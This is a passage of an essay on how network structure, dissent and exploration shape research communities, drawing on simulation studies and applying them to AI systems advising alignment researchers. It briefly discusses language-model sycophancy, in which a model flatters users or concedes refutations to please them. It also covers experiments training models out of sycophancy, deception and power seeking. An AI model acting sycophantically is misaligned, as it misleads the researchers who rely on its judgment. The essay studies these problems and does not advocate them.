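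He compared three networks: a complete network, where everyone sees everyone's results; a cycle, where each agent sees only its own results and those of two neighbors; and a wheel, which is a cycle plus a central agent linked to all the others. The cycle found the better method most often and the complete network least often, with the wheel in between. He then ran every possible network of up to six agents, and denser networks did worse on average. An earlier paper of his, *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), had found the same pattern in a simpler model, where agents know that one method succeeds half the time but not whether the other's success rate is 0.501 or 0.499. Denser networks also settled faster in that model. On a complete network, everyone sees a misleading run of results in the same round, which can make them all abandon the better method. On a cycle,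 only three agents see it, and the rest carry on producing data.

Dogmatic agents can have the same effect as poor communication. Zollman raised the upper limit on the starting values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from 4 into the thousands, which makes initial beliefs much harder to change. Up to a limit of 1,000, the results hardly changed. At around 3,000, the three networks were about equally reliable, all a little worse than the best arrangements. At still higher limits, the order reversed, and the complete network did best by far.

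To see why, suppose an agent correctly puts the better method's success rate at 0.5 but overrates the worse method, whose true rate is 0.499. If her tally for the worse method starts at 3 successes and 1 failure, she needs about 1,000 attempts with average luck to bring her estimate down to 0.5, which is one round of her own work. If it starts at 6,000 successes and 1,000 failures, she needs 2.5 million attempts. On a complete network of seven agents who all use the worse method, that much data arrives in about 360 rounds. On a cycle, it takes more than 800 rounds, or 2,500 if both of her neighbors have already switched to the better method.

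So dogmatism protects a well-connected community from giving up on a theory too early, but in a poorly connected one it can sustain disagreement for the whole run. Zollman concludes that diversity is good only if it lasts long enough to test the rival theories and then gives way to agreement, which he calls transient diversity. He says that diversity lasts indefinitely when dogmatism is combined with poor connection, which goes a little beyond the simulations. They stop at 10,000 rounds, and agents with large but finite tallies would presumably change their minds eventually if data kept arriving.

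### How hard the problem has to be

Zollman's suggestion that scientists might do better by talking less attracted a lot of attention. He wrote that the ranking of the three networks does not depend on the success rates. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the 2007 model over a wide range of settings, with at least 10,000 runs for each, in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They found that the advantage of the cycle mostly disappears.

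With ten agents making 1,000 attempts a round, the cycle's lead over the complete network is below two percentage points when the better method has a success rate of 0.51, and zero from 0.525 upward. At 0.525 the problem is fairly easy, since 1,000 attempts with each method favor the better one about 86 percent of the time. The lead also shrinks as communities grow or as agents collect more data per round. With a hundred agents and Zollman's original rates, the complete network got the right answer in 99.12 percent of runs and the cycle in all of them, but the complete network took 20 rounds on average and the cycle 1,977. Rosenstock and colleagues never found the complete network more accurate than the cycle, but in most settings it was equally accurate and much faster.

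They point out that the communities sparse networks do help are small, with little data and rival methods that are hard to tell apart, which is where cutting off information seems least sensible. They would rather have some agents keep investigating both methods, or have the community demand more data before it drops one. In a later review, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman accepts that the value of diversity depends critically on how difficult the problem is.

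Experiments on people give mixed support. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2008 experiment in which partly connected groups did better than fully connected ones on harder searches, and a large 2012 study in which fully connected groups did best even on complex tasks. Smaldino and colleagues explain the second result by noting that people in those groups kept trying different things even though they could see everyone's results. In a further experiment, players watched what their neighbors were doing and avoided duplicating it, which simulated agents that always choose the option with the higher estimate can't do.

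The case for transient diversity therefore looks stronger than the case for any particular network. Smaldino and colleagues find that transient diversity helps in several quite different kinds of model, as long as the problem is too hard for one individual to solve alone. Despite their criticism, Rosenstock and colleagues also count it among the more robust results.

### Thousands of users and one system

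Conceptual alignment research resembles the hard cases. The community is small, evidence is scarce, and experienced researchers can study two rival views for years and still be unable to tell which is better. If network structure affects any research community, it could affect this one, and an AI system that most of the researchers consult would change that structure.

If researchers all consulted the same AI model, their network would be closer to a wheel with the model at the center than to a complete network. Two people who put the same question to the model don't learn each other's results, because their sessions are separate. But the agent at the center of Zollman's wheel also learns from everyone on the rim, whereas a deployed model generally doesn't carry what one user tells it into another user's session. Information flows out to every user and little flows back, which was also roughly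 true of Palmer's paper.

In the simulations, a hundred agents on a complete network do well because together they make 100,000 new attempts per round, so one unlucky batch hardly matters. When a hundred users read the same model's opinion, their reading adds no new evidence. If misleading text in the training data makes the model favor one view, the effect is like giving every user the same unlucky batch, and adding more users doesn't reduce it.

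Sampling reduces this a little, because some users will get a minority answer, whereas every reader of Palmer's paper read the same conclusion. Researchers also have other sources, including each other. The experiments suggest that people can preserve some variety even when they all see the same things. It is much less clear whether they still do so when their shared source is an AI model that is fluent, patient and usually right.

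### Stubborn for a while, or for good

Enough new evidence can persuade Zollman's dogmatic agents to change their view. The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner modeled agents whom no evidence can persuade and who only try to win the others over, as a company selling a drug might. Such agents can prevent the community from ever agreeing. Rosenstock and colleagues note that well-connected communities cope with them better than sparsely connected ones, which is the opposite of Zollman's result.

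A small example shows how more connections can help agents abandon a worse method. Seven agents are using a method with a true success rate of 0.499, and all know that its rival has a rate of 0.5. One agent is biased and always reports a rate of 0.504. On a complete network, everyone pools six honest reports and the inflated one, which average 0.4997, so the honest agents eventually switch to the rival. On a cycle, the biased agent's neighbors each see two honest reports and the inflated one, which average 0.5007, so they stay with the worse method. But on the complete network, once the honest agents have switched, the only new reports about the worse method are the inflated ones, so its estimated rate rises again and some of them go back.

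The damage in this example comes from false reports. If an agent reports honestly but never gives up the worse method, the other six still get accurate data about it and can reject it. If she never gives up the better method, she keeps producing the data that would bring the others back to it, as Lykoudis might have done if he had been able to publish. Zollman's measure would count the community in the first case as a failure because it never becomes unanimous, even though six of its seven members have the right answer.

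A language model's weights usually stay fixed between releases. If a user presents a refutation, the model may concede the point, perhaps only out of sycophancy, but the next session starts from the same weights, with no record of the conversation unless someone supplies notes on it. In terms of Zollman's tallies, suppose the model starts at 3 and 1 in favor of a neglected view. If a user shows it twenty attempts, ten of which failed, the tally becomes 13 and 11. Without notes, the next session starts at 3 and 1 again.

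So the system will keep raising a refuted objection until its developer trains a new version on text that includes the refutation, and perhaps longer if that text is rare. A researcher who knows the answer can ignore the objection, but a newcomer will think it is still unresolved. The system can help supply diversity, but its users have to make that diversity transient, for instance by keeping a record of objections and replies and giving it to the model at the start of each session.

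Losing the record of a refutation would be an advantage if the refutation was mistaken, as Palmer's was. But although a new session discards the last user's objections, it keeps the influence of the training text, which usually reflects the consensus. A model trained on the medical literature of 1970 would have learned from Palmer's study and from sixteen years of work that took it for granted, so its default answer to a gastroenterologist asking what causes ulcers would very likely have been acid, not bacteria.

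### Other ways to keep rivals alive, and what they cost

Modelers have found many ways to prolong diversity. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2022) review them and ask which are worth encouraging. Besides sparse networks and stubbornness, their list includes confirmation bias, moderate distrust between groups, industrial secrecy, and ignoring what marginalized colleagues report. Each of these slows learning, which gives the community longer to test rival theories.

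Most ways of maintaining transient diversity have serious drawbacks. Mild confirmation bias improves a simulated community's results, but stronger bias splits the community into groups that never agree. When one group ignores another, the ignored group tends to end up with more accurate beliefs because it learns from everyone's data, while the group that ignores it does worse. Researchers who keep testing a bad treatment may hurt their patients. Industries can also exploit a lack of agreement, as when tobacco companies paid for research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease.

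Wu and O'Connor prefer to leave individual scientists alone and have funding bodies put most of their money into the most promising work and a smaller share into the rest. Where reviewers disagree about what is promising, funders could choose projects by a lottery weighted toward the favored ones. Wu and O'Connor see a fairness problem, since scientists who take unpromising projects are less likely to get credit for a discovery, and they suggest compensating them. They also think funders would need to protect laboratories that can't easily change direction.

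AI systems avoid much of this because a researcher can assign some sessions to a neglected approach without first making the system biased, distrustful or badly informed. Built-in stubbornness therefore looks like a poor way to get dissent from AI. A system that updates well and works on the neglected approach when asked would supply the same variety of work, and would also stop when asked.

Secrecy is harder to avoid. In one model that Wu and O'Connor describe, a group that reads everyone's results but publishes none of its own learns better than the rest of the community. Conversations with an AI system are private by default, so if a researcher gets a good objection from the system, the rest of the field benefits only if someone publishes it.

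The tobacco example also applies here, and it is more worrying. Producing arguments against a consensus used to take money or at least effort, but a system that can argue competently for any neglected position makes it possible with very little of either. An interested party could use such a system to keep a question looking open for a very long time if no experiment can settle it.

### Arguments in place of trials

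The discussion so far assumes that something in conceptual research corresponds to success and failure in the model. Zollman defines success fairly broadly, as a useful application of a theory, such as a model in population biology that explains something. The success rate is how often people who try to apply the theory succeed. Alignment researchers could keep a rough count of such successes. For example, Wentworth and Lorell worked out how an agent with incomplete preferences might complete them, which was a success for their side of the dispute, at least in their own view.

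In conceptual alignment research, as in the bandit model, the evidence for an approach comes mostly from people who work on it. If nobody thinks hard about agents with incomplete preferences, nobody will find the best arguments for or against them, and the field can lose the idea, as gastroenterology lost the hypothesis that bacteria cause ulcers.

Other features carry over badly. Each new batch of attempts in the model is new evidence, but hearing the same argument again in a philosophical debate is not. Suppose an agent starts with a tally of 2 and 2, hears Thornley's point about preferential gaps from twenty-five different sources, and counts each as a fresh success. Her tally goes to 27 and 2 and her estimate to 0.93, although she has heard only one argument. Simulated agents also agree about which attempts succeeded, while philosophers often can't agree on whether an objection has been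 answered. Smaldino and colleagues note that this whole family of models assumes that problems are well specified and that everyone ranks the solutions in the same way.

Shared errors of judgment are the most serious difficulty. In the simulations, delaying agreement helps because more data bring every estimate closer to the truth. But if readers judge an argument's success by a standard that slightly favors the worse approach, more arguments won't correct them. With rates as close as Zollman's, if everyone overrated the worse method by just 0.2 percentage points, it would appear to succeed 50.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the better one. Even unlimited data would then only make everyone more certain of the wrong answer. Delaying agreement in such a field may not make the eventual consensus more accurate, and it would still have the usual drawbacks.

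Zollman's review describes two attempts to represent arguments directly. Michael Mäs and Andreas Flache gave their agents separate reasons for and against a belief and let them exchange reasons, mostly with agents who already thought alike. This was enough to polarize the group. AnneMarie Borg and colleagues modeled theories as sets of claims that attack one another. In their simulations, whether communication helps depends on how agents share information and whether they are willing to pass on arguments against their own current position.

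A user of an AI system can act on that last condition. A model that presents the case for a neglected view along with the best objections to it gives the reader what she needs to drop the view later. A model that presents only the case for the view is closer to Holman and Bruner's company, even if every sentence it produces is true.

### Agents that hold several theories at once

In the models so far, a community stays diverse because its members believe different things, and some of them have to be wrong for a while. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) explores another possibility, in which each agent keeps several rival theories in mind. The idea comes from the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who argued that an accepted theory's failures often become visible only when people compare it with an incompatible rival.

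Their pluralist agents have beliefs on two levels. For every theory an agent has a set of predictions, meaning what she would expect to observe if the theory were true, and she also has a degree of support for the theory itself. The support for theory $k$ is a number $a_k$, and the probability she gives the theory is

$$q_k=\frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}.$$

After each observation, $a_k$ changes by the logarithm of the probability that theory $k$ had assigned to that observation. If two theories have equal support and an observation is four times as likely under the second, the second theory's probability rises to 0.8. Another such observation raises it to 0.94. Monist agents, the comparison group, have a single set of estimates and no record of which theory they came from.

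The example is again combustion, where phlogiston theory predicts that a burning solid loses weight and oxygen theory predicts that it gains weight. In the first simulation, sixteen pluralist agents see weight losses for eighty rounds and weight gains from then on. They favor phlogiston for some time after the switch, because the new observations must first offset the accumulated evidence for it. They then become uncertain and settle on oxygen. Monist agents would only revise their estimate of the weight, and their beliefs would not show a change of theory.

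In another simulation, eight agents observed only how much gas the burning solid took up, which both theories predict, and eight observed only the change in weight. When the two groups shared their predictions but not how strongly they supported each theory, the gas observers favored phlogiston and the weight observers favored oxygen. When they shared their support too, both groups settled on oxygen. A third simulation had four well-informed agents and twenty who saw very little of the new evidence. The twenty switched to oxygen within 600 rounds only if the agents shared their support. Compared with no communication, sharing only predictions made them slightly better at predicting but even slower to change theory.

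These results need careful interpretation, because the agents whose support spread through the network happened to be right. Zollman's review describes information cascades, in which sharing verdicts does harm. In one example, people take turns drawing three marbles from a bag and announcing whether they think it contains more red or more blue. If the first three say red, a fourth who drew two blue marbles and one red should reasonably say red too, and so will everyone after her. From then on, the announcements add practically no information, and all of them may be wrong. A community that passes on support for theories can therefore spread Palmer's mistaken conclusion as efficiently as Marshall's correct one.

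The model of Hallgren and colleagues also has a setting that resembles a language model's lack of memory. After each round, an agent's predictions under a theory slide back toward a fixed starting point. A retention parameter $\omega$ controls how far they slide, from all the way at 0 to not at all at 1. At 0.9, the value in two of the simulations, an agent's predictions never reflect more than about nine observations' worth of evidence, however long she watches the same quantity. Her support for each theory doesn't slide back, so she can change her mind permanently, whereas a new session with a language model resets both predictions and support.

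Pluralism looks like an attractive alternative to stubbornness because a pluralist agent can maintain a neglected theory while giving it a probability of 2 percent, so the theory can survive without anyone being irrational. An AI system that worked this way could tell a user which view it favors, how strongly, and what the rival view would predict. Hallgren and colleagues consider it an open question how far language models can represent and maintain rival theories in this way. They worry that a model that interprets everything through one theory could refine that theory without detecting that another explains the data better.

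But their simulations don't yet show that pluralism can keep a community from abandoning a theory too early, as stubbornness does in Zollman's models. Their agents receive observations whatever they believe, and both theories remain available throughout, so neither can be abandoned early. Hallgren and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the benefit of keeping a theory that is out of favor, or shown that pluralism improves discovery. In a bandit problem, agents who considered both theories but always worked on the more probable one would still all use the same method and stop collecting evidence about the other theory. A pluralist AI system could likewise describe every rival theory fairly but recommend the same one to each researcher who asks what to work on.

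## Exploration: when searching neglected ground helps a research community

A researcher is exploring when she works on something the community has neglected, even if she doesn't disagree with anybody. For example, she might accept that capable agents must maximize expected utility, and then work out how quickly training would close the last few gaps in an agent's preferences, if nobody has studied that. AI instances that all repeat Thornley's objection to the coherence argument are dissenting, but they aren't exploring.

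Dissent and exploration overlap when a dissenter proposes work on a neglected approach. Even then, the community learns nothing new about the approach until someone does the work.

It is also easier to check whether an AI system is exploring than whether its dissenting argument is sound. A researcher can search past work to see whether anyone has tried an approach, although the search will miss attempts that people abandoned without publishing. It is harder to tell when exploration helps, and modelers have disagreed about this for more than fifteen years.

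### Followers and mavericks

In Kitcher's and Zollman's models, researchers have only a few approaches to choose from. In Weisberg and Muldoon's *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009), simulated scientists have 10,201 to choose from, arranged on a 101-by-101 grid with similar approaches next to each other. An approach is a research question together with the instruments, methods of analysis and background theories that a scientist uses to answer it. Each approach has a height, which represents the significance of the truths it would reveal. The grid is flat, at height zero, except for two hills. The scientists start on the flat part and can't see the hills. They learn an approach's height by visiting it, and they leave a mark there, much like a publication, for others to find.

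Weisberg and Muldoon compared three kinds of scientist. Controls work alone and move to higher ground whenever they find it. Followers look at the eight neighboring approaches and prefer those that others have tried and that are higher than their own. Mavericks avoid approaches that others have tried.

Ten controls found both peaks in 95 of 100 runs, usually after a few thousand rounds. Ten followers never found both, and two hundred followers found both in only 12 percent of runs. Mavericks did much better than either group. When Weisberg and Muldoon added some mavericks to a population of followers, it explored much more of the hills. They concluded that mavericks also make followers more productive by helping them get unstuck.

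Part of this conclusion rested on programming errors. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, read the code and found that controls and followers did not behave as the article described. On flat ground, controls stood still 98 percent of the time. Followers moved to a visited neighbor if it was at least as high as their current square, when they should have moved only if it was higher. A follower on flat ground would therefore step onto a new square, treat the square it had just left as a visited neighbor, and step back, repeating this for the rest of the run.

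Almost any other rule would have done better than the original controls. Alexander and colleagues tested agents that wander at random on flat ground and head uphill once they reach a hill. Ten of these agents found both peaks in nearly 99 percent of runs, after 249 steps on average, while the original controls took 6,075 when they succeeded. The comparison slightly favors the new agents because they could sense which way was uphill and the controls could not.

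With the follower rule corrected, mavericks no longer helped followers. A hundred followers alone explored 23 percent of the hills in 1,000 rounds. With fifty mavericks added, the followers explored 21 percent and the mavericks 19 percent, so all of the population's gain came from ground that the mavericks covered. Followers seemed to hinder the mavericks, whose share fell to 12 percent when there were four hundred followers.

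Alexander and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of "division of cognitive labor." Scientists can work on different approaches, which they call epistemic coordination, or use different rules for choosing an approach, which they call cognitive diversity. A community can have the first without the second. To show this, they modeled swarms in which every agent follows the same rule, borrowed from models of fish and birds. Each agent steers away from others who come too close and otherwise travels in the same direction as its neighbors. Mavericks and followers were better than these swarms at finding both peaks only in groups of up to about thirty.

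This distinction matters a lot for AI because instances of one model have little cognitive diversity but could still coordinate if each avoided what the others were doing. The swarm and the mavericks can see where others are or have been, but AI instances in separate sessions can't unless someone keeps a shared record. Without that record, a hundred instances that avoid the published approaches may all move to the same unpublished approach.

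The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2014) argues in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited* that Weisberg and Muldoon's results suggest a community should consist entirely of mavericks only because of implausible modeling choices. In her own model, a mixture of explorers and followers does better, provided that scientists can move to new topics fairly freely and know enough about work unlike their own. The benefit grows as they become more flexible and better informed. AI systems seem well suited to these conditions, since they can change topic on request and have been exposed to far more literature than any person. But their knowledge is probably most limited on approaches that few people have written about, which are the ones that need exploring.

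Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, extended the landscape model and found another condition, that cognitive diversity and learning from others help only if the problem is difficult enough. The case for exploration still holds, but it is weaker than it was before the errors were discovered. Mavericks are useful for the ground they cover, but whether others benefit depends on the problem and on how well people can use what the mavericks find.

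### Why changing one assumption at a time can fail

Two smooth hills are a generous picture of a research problem. Modelers represent harder ones with an NK landscape, which comes from theoretical biology. An approach consists of $N$ yes-or-no decisions, and how much each decision contributes depends on $K$ of the others. The approach's score is the average contribution,

$$f(d)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi_i(d_i;S_i),$$

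where $\phi_i$ is the contribution of decision $d_i$ and $S_i$ is the set of $K$ other decisions that affect it. If $K$ is zero, a researcher can settle each decision separately and arrive at the best approach. As $K$ grows, the landscape becomes rugged, with many peaks of different heights.

An example with three decisions shows what can go wrong. Suppose a researcher wants to design an agent that doesn't resist being shut down. She has to decide whether to allow gaps in its preferences, whether it should consider earlier offers when it trades, and whether the people who judge its answers in post-training can mark two answers as incomparable. The conventional answer to each is no. Suppose also that the first decision's contribution depends on the second, the second's on the third, and the third's on the first, so $K$ is 1. A decision contributes 0.9 if it and the one it depends on are both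 yes, 0.6 if both are no, and 0.3 if they differ. These numbers are invented, but the decisions plausibly interact, since Thornley's defense of preferential gaps requires an agent that remembers what it has turned down.

| Decisions answered yes | Score of the approach |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6 |
| Any one | 0.4 |
| Any two | 0.5 |
| All three | 0.9 |

A researcher who starts from the conventional approach and tries one change at a time will find that each change makes things worse. Her tests will all be accurate, but she will wrongly conclude that the conventional approach is right. It is a local peak, meaning that no single change improves it, even though another approach scores much higher.

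Copying successful colleagues can trap a whole community on such a peak. Suppose Ada works with the conventional approach (0.6), Ben has made the first two changes (0.5), and Cleo has made only the first (0.4). In the first round and every third round after that, each researcher copies a better approach if they know of one. In the other rounds, each researcher tries one change at random and keeps it if it helps. If they always copy the best approach, Ben and Cleo adopt Ada's in the first round, and nobody ever gets above 0.6.

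Now suppose each of them copies a randomly chosen approach that scores higher than their own. Ben still copies Ada, since only her score is above his, but Cleo is equally likely to copy Ada or Ben. If she copies Ben, she has two rounds to find the third change, with a one-in-three chance each time. The group therefore has about a 28 percent chance of finding the best approach before the next round of copying. If they copied every round, that chance would be zero, because Cleo would drop Ben's approach before she had tried any changes to it.

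Larger simulations, with a hundred agents and twenty decisions, show the same pattern. Communities whose agents copied any approach better than their own started more slowly but usually finished with higher scores than communities whose agents always copied the best. This advantage was less reliable when agents copied in every round. Communities that always copied the best also did markedly worse as their networks became denser, while the others continued to do well. So a community may be able to keep its variety for a while without restricting who talks to whom. In mixed communities, however, agents who always copied the best could free-ride, doing well early on and later benefiting from what the others had found.

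### AI advice and the loss of variety

An AI system that tells every researcher which approach has been most successful makes that approach very easy to copy. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett have warned that widespread use of AI could produce scientific monocultures. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) explains that Messeri and Crockett distinguish a monoculture of knowers, in which everyone does science from a similar standpoint, from a monoculture of knowing, in which everyone does it in a similar way. A tool's developers have to choose which sources it consults and how it ranks results, and researchers who use it may adopt these choices without noticing. Users can then have an "illusion of exploratory breadth", believing that they are considering every possibility when they are considering only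 those the tool handles well.

Fazelpour and colleagues built a simulation to find out when this would do harm. A hundred agents each face twenty decisions, and an AI can advise on ten of them. In drug research, for example, it might advise on how to analyze the data but not on whether patients will take the medicine. Each agent can also change some decisions, which vary by agent, without help. Every round, an agent has a 10 or 20 percent chance of looking at its network neighbors and copying the best of them if that is an improvement. Otherwise it spends the round either asking the AI or trying to change one decision by itself, whether or not it finds an improvement. The researchers ran every setting 1,000 times and compared the results with otherwise identical communities that had no AI.

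They varied how far the problem splits into two separate halves, a property they call modularity. In their main setting, each decision's contribution depends on ten decisions, including itself. At a modularity of 0.7, an average of seven of those ten are in the same half as the decision, so the AI can advise on all of them or none. At a modularity of 1, all ten are in the same half, so the two halves are separate problems.

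The first AI that Fazelpour and colleagues tested told every agent to copy the ten AI-advised decisions of whichever agent currently had the highest score. This reduced diversity by about 25 percent on average. They measured diversity by counting the decisions on which two agents differed, averaging this over all pairs, and adding it up over the run. When modularity was 0.8 or more and agents used the AI in moderation, the community still found better approaches than it would have without the AI. At 0.7 or below, the AI made little difference at best, and heavy use did harm.

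The shutdown example shows why modularity matters so much. Suppose the AI can advise only on the first two decisions, and the leading researcher has made all three changes. The AI therefore tells everyone to make the first two changes. A colleague who has made only the third would go from 0.4 to 0.9 by following this advice. A colleague who has made none of them would fall from 0.6 to 0.5, so she refuses and loses a round she could have spent on her own ideas.

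These lost rounds were one of the two ways uniform advice reduced diversity. The other was premature convergence, in which agents followed good early advice to a local peak and stayed there. Communities whose agents could handle only five decisions without help still benefited slightly from the advice at the end. When agents could handle fifteen, the early gains often turned into losses, because these communities explored well without advice and had more to lose.

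Fazelpour and colleagues had a second AI pick an agent at random from the top tenth and recommend that agent's choices. This randomized advice worked well when the two halves of the problem were fully separate, even with heavy use. When the halves were closely linked, it was as unhelpful as uniform advice, because the recommendations were varied but didn't fit the agents' situations.

A third AI tailored its advice to each agent. It looked at all twenty of the agent's decisions and recommended whichever single change, among the ten it could advise on, would improve that agent's score the most. Communities with this AI did better than those without it across a broad range of conditions, including many where uniform advice had failed. When they used it sparingly, their diversity stayed the same or rose slightly. In a further test, an AI recommended another agent's ten choices as a package,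 as the uniform adviser did, but chose the package that would suit the asker best. This AI also did much better than uniform advice, so the fit with the asker's situation explains much of the difference.

The personalized AI was weakest when the two halves of the problem were fully separate. Fazelpour and colleagues suggest this may be because it considers only one change at a time. In the shutdown example, someone who has made only the first change scores 0.4. Her best single step is to undo that change, which raises her score to 0.6 but leaves her stuck there. If she instead tried changes at random and kept the first that helped, she would have a two-in-three chance of ending up at 0.9. A version of the AI that could recommend two changes at once did better. Communities also gained more when agents focused their own exploration on decisions the AI could not advise on.

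All of this depends on generous assumptions. The personalized AI has perfect information about how well each change would work, although a version that made some mistakes performed only slightly worse. The agents recognize bad advice at once and lose only one round by asking for it. Real researchers often ask for help because they can't judge the answer themselves, so Fazelpour and colleagues expect bad advice to harm them much more.

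### Would dissenting advice do better?

The uniform and randomized advisers spread choices that are already successful, and the personalized one recommends whatever helps most, popular or not. None of them dissents, so any lesson about dissent is an inference. The model also can't test the effect of an AI recommending an approach that looks worse for now, because the agents accept a change only if it raises their score immediately.

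That is sometimes the right response. In the shutdown example, an AI that objects only to the assumption of complete preferences recommends a change that takes the researcher from 0.6 to 0.4. Proposing all three changes together would take her to 0.9. The advisers in the simulation could make an equivalent proposal only if some agent was already using that combination or it was at most two changes away. Dissent may therefore be more useful when it offers a worked-out alternative than when it targets a single assumption. Such an alternative is also much harder to produce, because twenty yes-or-no decisions allow more than a million combinations, and most of them will be poor.

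The problem with uniform advice probably applies to dissent too, at least in conceptual alignment research, where the decisions seem closely linked. Whether preferential gaps are a weakness depends on how the agent plans, and whether training could preserve them depends on how people judge its answers. So an objection that helps one researcher may be useless to a colleague who starts from other assumptions. This is a reason to tell an AI system one's assumptions before asking it for objections.

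But a system that knows a user's assumptions can also use them to please her. Fazelpour and colleagues warn that personalization could strengthen confirmation bias. Their model can't represent this effect, because its agents see the true scores and have no beliefs that could be wrong. If a language model is sycophantic, advice tailored to each user might be less useful than the same objection given to everyone.

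### Automated alignment researchers

Experiments in which language models do research are starting to provide evidence that doesn't depend on simulated agents. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports one such experiment from a fellowship program at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. AI agents looked for ways to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behavior, including sycophancy, deception and power seeking.

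Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on one behavior at a time. For each method, an agent read a survey of the literature and a leaderboard of earlier results, proposed a way to train the model, and wrote a short paper describing it. The agent trained the model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The scores and code went to a forum that all five agents could read. A run lasted up to 48 hours, and the agents proposed 1,601 methods in total. For every behavior, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

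To measure the diversity of ideas, Chen and colleagues had an AI agent sort the known methods for each behavior into seven to ten families, and then assigned every proposal to one of them. They calculated the Shannon entropy of successive groups of 41 proposals,

$$H=-\sum_f p_f\log_2 p_f,$$

where $p_f$ is the share of proposals that belong to family $f$. Entropy is zero if every proposal comes from the same family, 1 bit if they are evenly split between two, and 3 bits if they are evenly split among eight.

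On average, diversity was about half its maximum and declined slightly over a run, while the scores kept improving. Chen and colleagues conclude that the breadth of exploration does not correlate with performance, but this result is weak evidence against exploration. They tracked the best score so far, which can never fall, so it would have risen alongside almost any pattern of diversity. The diversity measure also sorts methods into families taken from existing literature, so even a method unlike anything in that literature has to go into one of them.

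The agents stayed close to published methods. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, as a 2023 paper had done. For power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two answers. The agents could change methods in response to their scores, and for two behaviors they switched to preference optimization partway through because it worked better.

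Chen and colleagues also tested whether a more diverse start would help. They collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers and used them in runs on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests. Seven teams of five agents received no human idea, seven received one idea to share, and seven received five different ideas. Teams with five ideas began with more variety than teams sharing one (1.9 bits compared with 1.5), but the difference was gone after about twenty proposals. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, which is roughly the value when ten of every eleven proposals come from the same family. The human ideas did not improve the results, and teams without them finished slightly ahead, though well within the margin of error.

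The experiment shows that different starting points don't keep a team diverse when agents can abandon their starting idea after a fair try and can all see which methods are winning. It didn't test what would have happened if each agent had stayed with its own idea for longer, so it doesn't show that diversity is useless. In Zollman's model, diversity helps only if it lasts long enough for the community to test the rival ideas.

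One way to sustain exploration is to hide agents' scores from one another. Chen and colleagues removed the forum and leaderboard in a single run on sycophancy, and the agents closed 17.1 percent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 23.3 percent when they could see each other's results. But repeated runs of the same setup differed by more than this, so it is unclear whether sharing results helped.

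A further test came closer to making the agents mavericks. For sycophancy and power seeking, Chen and colleagues let an agent train a model only if an AI judge rated its proposal above 60 out of 100 for surprise. Agents could try again without limit. The judges' novelty ratings for the winning methods rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. These methods still beat the benchmark scores of the unrestricted run on sycophancy and matched them on power seeking.

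The results differed when another AI tried to provoke the bad behavior in open-ended conversations. The novel method for power seeking was far safer than the unrestricted one, but the novel method for sycophancy was worse than its unrestricted counterpart and barely improved on the untrained model. With only two behaviors, these results are hard to interpret, but they do suggest that agents settle on familiar methods while good unfamiliar ones remain, and that researchers can require novelty without hurting results much when a benchmark filters out the methods that fail.

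Another group has given AI agents the roles from Weisberg and Muldoon's model. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a system of about ten thousand agents, in which a few hundred leads direct assistants and compete for computing time. Some leads are mavericks who propose risky work, some are followers, and some are skeptics who try to replicate or refute other agents' results. The leads present their results to the whole population only at intervals, so that different approaches have time to develop before everyone sees which one is ahead.

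When Asaria and colleagues asked this population to improve the early training of language models, without naming a technique, its work converged on building a larger model out of a smaller trained one. One laboratory in the system reported that this saves about 30 percent of the computing power, but others that tested the claim did not all agree. We cannot tell whether the mavericks contributed anything, because Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their system with a differently organized one that has the same computing budget. No outside reviewers have checked the papers.

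Agents in both experiments could find out how well an idea worked by training a model and measuring it. For Chen and colleagues' agents this took little more than half an hour, and the whole team could then see the result on a leaderboard. A bad idea therefore wastes little time, and a team that settles on the wrong family of methods has a good chance of noticing. A researcher who explores a neglected view about the preferences of future agents gets no such score, so it is hard for her to tell whether to continue and for her colleagues to tell whether to follow her. Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

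Even when research can be scored, the choice of score matters a lot. Chen and colleagues had one team work on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing, and scored the team on a single benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2 percent of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other. In conceptual research, the closest thing to a benchmark is the judgment of readers. If an AI system tries hundreds of neglected arguments and keeps those that one group of readers likes, it may end up with arguments that convince only that group.

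## Pursuing or defending a view without believing it

A person or an AI can work on a view, or argue for it, without believing it. This matters because most neglected approaches fail, so a researcher who explores one usually has good reason to expect hers to fail too. If people had to believe in an approach before working on it, only those who overrate their chances would explore neglected ones. Requiring belief would seem to be a bigger problem for AI systems, since users want them to report their probabilities honestly, and a well-calibrated system will give most neglected views a low probability.

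### Four attitudes to one claim

The claim that highly capable AI agents will keep gaps in their preferences contradicts the conclusion of the coherence argument. A researcher believes this claim if she thinks it is true. She accepts it for a purpose if she uses it as a premise in a particular piece of work. For example, she might assume the gaps while designing the rest of a shutdown mechanism, even though she doubts they would survive training. She pursues the claim if she works on it, perhaps by spending a year finding out whether training could preserve such gaps. She advocates it if she argues for it in public, perhaps at a seminar where nobody else will.

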